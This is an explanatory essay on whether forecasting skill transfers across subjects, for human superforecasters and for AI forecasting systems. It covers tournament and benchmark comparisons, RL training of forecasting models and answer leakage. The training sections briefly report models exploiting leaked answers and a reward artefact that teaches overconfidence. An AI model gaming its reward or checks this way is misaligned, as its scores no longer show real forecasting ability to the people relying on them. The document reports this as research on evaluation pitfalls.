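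Near transfer is much less controversial. According to *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis of 393 effect sizes, children improved on memory tasks in proportion to how closely the tasks resembled the training, while their intelligence and school results were essentially unaffected. If forecasting works the same way, practice on elections should help with referendums, less with coalition talks and perhaps not at all with exchange rates.

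This is compatible with the Good Judgment Project's results. Brain-training programmes try to strengthen a general capacity through exercise, whereas the project taught people rules for forecasting and then asked them to forecast. Psychologists would call this near transfer, because the topics varied but the task was the one people had learned about. However, the project's control group received no training of any kind, so research on control groups suggests that some of the 6% to 12% improvement may reflect the encouragement of having been on a course.

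### Forecasting AI progress

General forecasting skill might fail where a subject is new or feedback is scarce. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

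Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own domain. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best and worst groups of participants, and the difference wasn't significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. We would expect superforecasters to match the experts if much of their skill is general.

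That standard was fairly low, though. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule of predicting no change or a rule of extending current trends. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

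The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models (mathematics problems, exam questions and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
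| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. On the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave the Olympiad result 2.3% would be penalized 5.4 bits, compared with 3.5 bits for one who gave it 8.6%. The four errors are correlated, however, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would probably have made all of them.

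The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both subjects the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate where change was slow and less accurate where it was fast. A habit of staying near the status quo, which was useful in the IARPA tournament, would produce this pattern.

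Forecasts of the long-run risks can't be scored yet. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether people who were more accurate on the 38 short-run questions held different views about catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. We therefore can't use the short-run scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. Accurate forecasters might still be better judges of these risks. The correlations could be close to zero because less accurate forecasters erred equally in both directions, and a score based on 38 questions, several of them closely related, is a noisy measure of skill.

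The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems of a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader replied that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked. The score still came about five years earlier than the experts had forecast.

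The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the newest results, from April and May 2026. Panellists had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters rated it again. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On some questions, the superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts did. For example, their median year for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

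For the end of 2026, the medians were 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3.4 for experts, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters in both groups have clearly responded to evidence. The outcomes of the later questions will show whether they have learned to anticipate AI progress or are only catching up with it.

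### Separating ability from transfer

The superforecasters' lasting lead, the results of the Forecasting Proficiency Test and the parity with experts in 2022 are evidence of a common cause, namely that some people have abilities that help them on most subjects. None of these findings shows transfer. Selection may also exaggerate the effect of the common cause. The people in these studies volunteered, and many stayed for months and picked their own questions, whereas the members of the public used for comparison may have had less reason to try.

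Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found transfer, but only between related tasks. Chang and colleagues showed that teaching general methods improves forecasts on many political and economic questions, though some of the gain came from more frequent updating. This is not quite the same as transfer, because the training had no source domain, so we can't calculate a transfer coefficient from it.

A direct test would have people practise on elections and then forecast economic events, with an active control group. It would need many questions. In the earlier example, distinguishing a drop of 0.01 in the Brier score from luck took about 400 questions, and a season of the IARPA tournament had only 100 to 150. Adding forecasters wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of events.

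## How accurate AI forecasters are on different kinds of question

An AI forecaster can answer hundreds of questions on any subject, so researchers can test it across subjects more easily than they can test a person. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about the next few months. There is much less evidence on their accuracy in particular subjects, and most of it comes from older models.

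### How a scaffold produces a forecast

Most AI forecasters are one or more general-purpose language models run by a scaffold, a program that has them search for information, break the question into parts, forecast several times and combine the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system by Cassi AI that writes sub-questions and search queries, retrieves documents, and discards any that are old or irrelevant. Several models then forecast separately, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

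On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. They may all have relied on the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't show that any of them is right.

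Metaculus (2026) reviewed 11 of its own analyses and about 80 outside works to find out what makes AI forecasters accurate. In its early tournaments the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots that used the newest models finished in the top five. By autumn 2025 scaffolds, the software built around a model, mattered too. The five best scaffolded bots beat a simple one by 5 to 11 points per question, at a time when new models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. On that basis, Metaculus equates a good scaffold with about nine months of progress in the models.

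Many scaffolds also correct the final number. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two constants, a and b, to past forecasts and outcomes, and replaces the probability p with p′, where

log(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p ÷ (1 − p))

With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1). Metaculus found that this method improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But the best correction may differ between domains, as with human calibration training.

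Developers often test their systems on past events, giving the model only documents from before the outcome. They can rerun the same question after every change to the scaffold, which they couldn't do with a person who remembers the answer. But later information can leak in through search results or the model's training data. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, with leaks in 1.65% of search results. Metaculus doesn't accept such tests as proof of parity with people, and the main comparisons use questions that were still open when the systems answered.

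### Metaculus's bots and professionals

One of these comparisons, Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), has three parts. A leaderboard ranks standard models that all receive the same instructions, developers enter their own bots in tournaments, and people answer some of the same questions to provide a human baseline. These people include professional forecasters whom Metaculus chooses for their track records on the site.

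*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results of the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions. According to Metaculus, each question was open to the bots for an hour and a half and to the professionals for three days. The professionals could also read each other's forecasts and comments, which Metaculus hid from the bots. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

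The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the outcome ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 66% and it happens, the bots score −9.5. The bots averaged −1.25 over the 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −1.25 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which would mean a probability 18% lower.

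The two intervals don't overlap, so the bots almost certainly improved relative to the professionals. But the spring interval includes zero, so the result doesn't show which team was better. The professionals scored higher on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. Combining forecasts probably helped the bots more than the professionals, because each professional had already been able to learn from the others' forecasts. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, which was worse than small teams of bots did.

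Metaculus also gives the bot team's average score for each type of question.

| Question type | Questions, spring 2026 | Score, second quarter of 2025 | Score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Continuous numeric | 21 | −23.2 | 3.47 |

Metaculus warns against giving these figures much weight because the samples are small. The figures are also broken down by question format rather than by domain. A numeric question may be about petrol or Airbus's aircraft deliveries, so we can't infer from the bots' lead on numeric questions which domains they forecast well.

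Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, again too close to zero to separate the teams. This time only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Progress has been faster than a simple trend implied. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its professionals by mid-2027, though it based that projection on standard models without elaborate scaffolds.

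### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the other main comparison, ForecastBench. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and forecasters see what the market's price was ten days before their answers are due.

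In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering new ones since, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty before comparing them.

This claim is weaker than it may sound. The test assumes that a system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a shortfall at least as large as the one observed. That probability was 41% for Cassi AI's system and 14% to 16% for those of xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these figures is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but a small or noisy sample could produce them even if the systems were somewhat worse.

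Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates.

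The institute notes that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that its difficulty adjustment becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. It says the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and it planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison is unfair to people. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, points out that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The objection to ForecastBench is reasonable, but it applies much less to FutureEval, where the professionals answer new questions each season and can talk to each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier comparisons, in which the professionals won by a wide margin. The spring and summer results, published later, were nearly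 level.

Good Judgment also objects that two of the institute's examples of market questions are really dataset questions. One asks whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, and the other whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks. Two examples don't show how common dataset questions are among the market questions, but if there are many, success on market questions is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting one-off events.

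Good Judgment's third objection is that an AI system may just be following the market. In an earlier analysis by the institute, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market without beating it and listed market prices among its main sources. Superforecasters put the probability of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but on the logarithmic score a market at 92% does only 0.12 bits worse than a forecast of 100%, so this one decision is weak evidence about who forecasts better.

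### Beating the market price

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examines the copying problem using ForecastBench's published code and 423,396 forecasts. This pseudonymous forum post shows that the benchmark scores market questions relative to the market itself:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due

Anyone who submitted that day's price would score zero, and a negative score means beating the market. The leaderboard converts this into an index on which higher is better:

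index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average Brier score of the market))

In August 2026, the market's average was 0.077, so the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.017 gave them an index of 75.6, compared with 76.6 for Cassi's system. Submitting the ten-day-old price that forecasters saw would have given an index of 70.9.

Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market, and 442 were significantly worse. With so many tests, some sets would look better than the market by luck alone, and after a correction for this, none was significantly better. Only Cassi's system (−0.022) and the superforecasters (−0.017) came close, and both would be significantly better without the correction.

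Dominus argues that an uncorrected test is appropriate for these two because other people had already singled them out. That is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it had ranked highest, probably on many of the same questions.

The test was also harder than Dominus's description suggests. The post says that no entrant demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the adjusted scores use a later, more accurate price (a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084), so a forecaster could improve on the price it was shown and still fail the test.

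The benchmark's baseline models provide more direct evidence that prices matter. They answered the same questions with and without the price, and typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the score of 50 for answering 50% to everything. Even with the price, they would have done better by submitting it unchanged. Most of them had no news or search tools, so a system with those tools might depend on the price much less.

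A system that relies on market prices can forecast accurately in many domains with little information of its own about any of them, because the prices already reflect what traders know. Its accuracy across domains on ForecastBench may therefore not show general skill.

### The Metaculus Cups

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in the summer Cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth. It was the first time an AI had won. According to Alexander, forecasters on Metaculus had given an AI win a 15% chance during the Cup.

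Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, describes the Cup results as more like exhibition matches than stringent comparisons. With hundreds of entrants and only fifty questions, luck strongly affects who finishes first. Partway through the summer, only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again, and a Preseen bot that had done well in the spring was 40th. Metaculus's simple bot finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but many of those entrants answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also finished 33rd.

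### Accuracy by subject

Most of these comparisons report an average over all subjects, but Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked at subjects separately. They began with about 10,000 questions from forecasting platforms, removed those that were trivial or too local, and selected 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered them from memory: OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models then answered each question again with up to ten news extracts published before the question was written. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the four models.

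| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |

Added news helped in finance and sports but reduced accuracy in entertainment, technology and, to a lesser extent, geopolitics. Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which it misled the models:

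- **Recency bias.** One model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on a certain day, then changed its answer after reading that the index was close to record highs.
- **Reliance on rumours.** Headlines about possible tariffs persuaded a model that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. A rise was under discussion, but the government didn't impose it in time.
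- **Definition drift.** A model first took MATS to be an academic programme that opens applications in March, which was right, but the news extracts led it to think of the Mid-America Trucking Show.

GPT-5 was at least as accurate with news as without it in all six categories, so the declines in accuracy came entirely from the other three models. This suggests that better models may handle misleading news better, but with 25 questions per category, a single answer changes a model's score by four percentage points.

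The Brier scores in the study are harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If it had always given more than 50% to the answer it chose, its score could not have been worse than 0.34, even if it had been completely confident in every wrong answer. Models probably sometimes stated their confidence in "no", and the scoring treated it as the probability of "yes".

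The geopolitical questions may also have been easier, which could explain why the models were 85% accurate in geopolitics and 47% accurate in finance. Human scores on the same questions would help to separate the models' skill from the difficulty of the questions.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 older models on 464 questions from 2024, giving them news summaries. The two largest categories were politics, and economics and finance. Eleven of the models had better (lower) Brier scores in politics. OpenAI's o3, the best model overall, scored 0.120 in politics and 0.135 in economics and finance. Lu suggests that models handle numbers poorly, and that splitting one economic figure into several yes-or-no questions about ranges makes the task harder.

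Alexander has tentatively suggested that AI has a special advantage in finance. Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on finance, and some developers report large trading profits. In July 2026, Alexander's best guess was that bots were very slightly better than top humans in finance and very slightly worse in everything else.

Both findings could be true. A model can score poorly in finance because prices are hard to predict and still do better than people, who find them hard to predict too. The newer systems also have scaffolds that can collect data and run calculations, which Lu's models lacked. The bots' lead on numeric questions in the spring and their early success on ForecastBench's dataset questions fit this explanation. But a single tournament win in finance could be due to luck, as could one in the Metaculus Cup.

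### Long-range and unusual questions

All these tests favour questions that can be settled soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander describes conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute about other kinds of question, to which success on these tests may not carry over.

Conditional questions ask how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The researchers were preparing a new test. They believed that the systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

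Causal questions are harder still. A weak economy may help the Democrats win and then persist after the election, so a high chance of a weak economy given a Democratic victory doesn't mean that the victory would cause it. Nobody can rerun a real election, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and play on many times to see the effect. Skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to real policy, but researchers can use the game to test whether systems can tell a causal question from a conditional one.

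AI progress is another weak point. Alexander says that both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated it, as the superforecasters did in 2022. In summer 2026, for example, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Some of the researchers see these errors as a single correlated failure that may not recur. Others suspect that historical base rates, which are a good starting point on most subjects, are a poor one when a technology is advancing quickly.

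There is even less evidence on long-range forecasts, because scoring them takes decades. An ideal experiment would ask a model with no knowledge of modern events to predict them, but it is hard to remove every trace of those events from the training data. Alexander asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He was reluctant to accept these figures because the question was so unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate.

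### General capability and forecasting skill

More capable models usually forecast better, often in many subjects. In Lu's results, o3 had better (lower) Brier scores than OpenAI's older GPT-4o in six of seven categories. o3 scored 0.135 to GPT-4o's 0.195 in economics, 0.120 to 0.169 in politics, and 0.149 to 0.245 in science and technology. The exception was arts and recreation, which had only 16 questions.

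As with people who forecast well in several domains, this may reflect a common cause rather than transfer. OpenAI changed many things between GPT-4o and o3. For instance, GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff was September 2023 and o3's was May 2024, so o3 probably had more information about recent events in every category before it received any news.

Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in each pair used the same model and prompt, but one reasoned for longer, and it did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the bot that reasoned for longer had an average score of 11.3, compared with 4.6 for the other. Extra training data can't explain this gain, so longer reasoning seems to help across a broad mix of questions. But the model hadn't learned anything new in one domain that it could then apply in another.

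## Whether training a model in one domain improves it in others

The direct test of transfer is to train a model in one domain and score it in another. When DragonGod asked about this in 2022, the only example that came up was DeepMind's Gato, which is now mainly of historical interest. Gato trained on many tasks at once and may have learned each from its own data, and its tasks, such as playing games and captioning pictures, weren't forecasting. Researchers have since trained models to forecast, mostly using questions about the news for language models and series of measurements, such as wind speed, for numerical models.

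### Learning from resolved questions

Reinforcement learning gives a model a reward for each answer and adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards become more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, applied it to forecasting. Benjamin Turtel and two of his co-authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models. Their method has four steps:

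1. The model receives a yes-or-no question about a past event, with news headlines from before a chosen date.
2. It writes out its reasoning and states a probability. It does this four times for the same question.
3. A program looks up the outcome and gives each forecast a reward equal to minus its Brier score.
4. The program subtracts the average reward for that question, then makes the reasoning behind the above-average forecasts more likely and the rest less likely.

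For example, suppose the four forecasts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the real chance of the event is 70%. The table shows each forecast's reward compared with the average of the four.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 |

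A single outcome pushes the model towards 90% or 60%, but many outcomes together push it towards the correct probability, so training needs thousands of questions.

The standard version of the algorithm also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the four rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.06 if the event happens and 0.17 if it doesn't, so the division magnifies the small gains from confident forecasts more than the large losses. A forecast of 90% would then get the highest average reward, and the model would learn to be overconfident. This happened when Turtel and colleagues used the standard version, and 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, 7.9% were, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish or mixed English and Chinese, and the researchers had to add penalties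 for that.

The finished model had 14 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and about 100,000 program-generated questions. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, its combined forecast from seven attempts had a Brier score of 0.190. Before this training, the model scored 0.215. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. Calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

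*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available approximation to the true probabilities. If the market's score of 0.151 is therefore the lowest achievable, training removed 0.025 of the 0.064 avoidable error, or 39%, though some of that reduction probably came from combining seven attempts. We can't calculate a transfer coefficient, which also requires the improvement in another domain, because the test questions came from the same market as most of the human-written training questions.

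### How leaked outcomes can fake a gain

A model trained or tested on past events can have access to the outcomes it is supposed to predict. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this leakage. In feature leakage, the information supplied with a question includes something from after the forecast date. In parametric leakage, the model saw the outcome in its original training data and can recall it.

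Either kind can look like transfer. Suppose the headlines reveal the outcome of one question in ten, and a model learns to spot these questions and answer 0% or 100%. If its Brier score was 0.20 both on these questions and on the rest, its average falls to 0.18, though it is no better at forecasting. If the researchers collected headlines for the target domain in the same way, the trick works there too, and the transfer coefficient is 1.

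Turtel and colleagues dated every test forecast after the last training question had resolved, and had OpenAI's o3 flag headlines that revealed too much. They also dropped test questions that were due to close after they built the dataset. A question such as "Will X happen before the end of next year?" can resolve early only if X happens, so if it has already resolved, the answer must be yes. They trained the model on each question only once, because it could have memorised the outcomes on a second pass.

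Training questions that leak their answers can make a model worse at forecasting. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on the same number of questions with the leaks removed improved the model.

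Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, looked for leakage inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, to compare cases in which a model picked the market's favourite at the time with cases in which it picked the eventual winner. This gave them candidate features for date awareness and hindsight, which they then tested on questions about company takeovers and the growth of drug companies. Strengthening a date-awareness feature made the model rely less on later knowledge, but suppressing the hindsight features didn't help. A feature found in one domain therefore worked in two others, but it reduced reliance on later knowledge rather than improving accuracy. On the original market questions, strengthening the features didn't reliably change the answers.

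Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid the problem. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a training environment that uses such questions. The model searches for its own evidence and is rewarded once the outcome is known, so training can go only as fast as the events unfold.

### From generated questions to human ones

In Lightning Rod's next experiment, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news articles. The reward was the logarithmic score. They tested the model on 500 later questions from the same program and on a second set of 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus.

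| Forecaster | Generated questions: Brier score | Calibration error | Metaculus questions: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.243 | 0.173 | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Untrained model, median of seven forecasts | 0.248 | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Trained model | 0.198 | 0.060 | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, a larger untrained model | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.211 | 0.191 |

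The gain was larger on Metaculus questions than on generated questions, the kind the model had trained on. If the floor is zero for both sets, training removed 18.6% of the avoidable error on the generated questions and 27.5% on Metaculus, which gives a transfer coefficient of about 1.5. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Metaculus questions get more news coverage, so the model had better information. If so, the floor is probably lower for Metaculus. With floors of 0.15 for the generated questions and 0.05 for Metaculus, the coefficient would be 0.7.

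Neither figure measures transfer between subjects, because the generated questions covered politics, economics and company news, and Metaculus covers those subjects too. The experiment shows that the gain didn't depend on how the program writes questions, but it doesn't show that a model trained on politics gets better at economics.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better discrimination. A Brier score includes a penalty for miscalibration, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the gap were the same at every level of confidence, this penalty would equal the square of the calibration error. On Metaculus, the penalty would then have fallen from 0.047 to 0.011. That drop would account for just over half of the improvement in the Brier score, and better discrimination would account for the rest. The split is similar for the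 generated questions.

But the gaps may not be even, and the model may mainly have learned that "yes" is uncommon, as may have happened in Turtel's experiment with five scoring rules. If the answer was "yes" for 27% of the generated test questions, as it was for the training questions in that experiment, a forecaster who gave every question a 27% chance would have scored 0.197, about the same as the trained model. Almost all of the gain on those questions would then be calibration, and some of it would carry over to any set of questions in which "yes" is uncommon. Scoring such a constant forecast on both sets would help settle this.

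### From one form of question to another

Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 52,000 questions that required a name or a place rather than a yes or no. One question, generated in the same way from a later article, was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. The model gives its best guess and the probability q that it is right, and scores 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. Higher scores are better, and an answer given with zero confidence scores 0. The training reward was this score plus one point for a correct answer, because without the extra point the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

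They also trained versions of the model on different mixtures of questions, which shows how training on one form of question affects performance on the other. The table gives each version's score on free-form questions from the Guardian.

| Training questions | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| 20,000 yes-or-no questions | 0.004 |
| 10,000 of each form | 0.065 |
| 20,000 free-form questions | 0.086 |

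Training on yes-or-no questions produced a gain of 0.013 on free-form questions, about 14% of the 0.095 gain from training on free-form questions themselves. A model trained only on free-form questions didn't improve on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Thinking of plausible candidates for prime minister may be a different skill from judging whether a named candidate will succeed. But the form of the question may not be the only cause, because the training questions also covered different subjects. The yes-or-no questions came from the prediction market Manifold and the free-form ones from Forbes articles.

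The final model trained on both forms. It scored better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 free-form questions from five news outlets that had supplied none of its training data. Its answers had become both more accurate and better calibrated, so it had learned more than the habits of a few newspapers. But the five outlets covered many of the same subjects as those it had trained on.

Chandak and colleagues also tested the model on questions that weren't forecasts: short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and exam questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro). Its calibration improved on all three. This is the widest transfer in any of these experiments, and wider than Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in people. It makes sense if the model had learned a general habit of checking how sure it was. But this is transfer of calibration, and better calibration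 doesn't give a model more knowledge of a subject such as chemistry.

Some basic reasoning about probability got worse. The chances a forecaster gives to an event and to its not happening should add up to 100%. On questions about events up to 2028, the trained model broke this rule more than the original did, and its score for such errors rose from 0.043 to 0.063. Averaged over ten checks of this kind, its consistency improved by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. (The paper's main text gives larger improvements, 44% and 19%.)

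### Search skills and narrow subjects

These models were all given their news, but Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model run its own searches during training, so the reward also depended on how well it looked for evidence. They trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions, tested it on 265 later ones, and filtered the search results for leaks. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

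The trained model's forecasts were still poor, even though knowing when to stop searching seems like a skill that would help in any domain. Its Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to every question, while the market price scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues stress that it beat Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.256, but a difference of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be luck. The questions were hard, since the researchers left out any for which the market price put one outcome above 90%, but the result shows that calibration can improve a lot without the forecasts becoming useful.

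Afifi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jeen and others (2026), who trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. Its score rose by 7 points with research notes for each question and by 3 points without them. So such training seems to teach, in part, how to use evidence, which every domain requires.

Lightning Rod has also trained a small model on more than 2,000 questions about Donald Trump's behaviour. A gain on similar questions is useful for predicting what he will do, but it is narrow. The model may have learned how often he carries out a threat or meets his own deadlines, which could mislead it about a more cautious politician. A test of transfer would compare it with the same model without this training, first on questions about other leaders and then on a different subject, such as company earnings.

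A design that would suit this problem appears in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which concerns scientific evidence rather than world events. The researchers train a classifier on every domain except one, test it on the one they left out, and calculate

retention = (score without that domain − untrained score) ÷ (score with all domains − untrained score)

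If the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.24 on economics, training on all subjects lowered it to 0.18, and training on all subjects except economics lowered it to 0.21, retention would be 50%. Unlike the transfer coefficient, retention can be calculated without guessing the irreducible error, because it compares the model with one that was trained on the subject. The researchers also calculate retention separately for calibration and discrimination. None of the forecasting experiments above left out a subject in this way.

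*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) holds out whole datasets, but its forecaster predicts what another language model will do. After training on two datasets and brief fine-tuning on a third, the forecaster improved on the third in every case. Some of that improvement may have come from the fine-tuning itself.

### Numerical series

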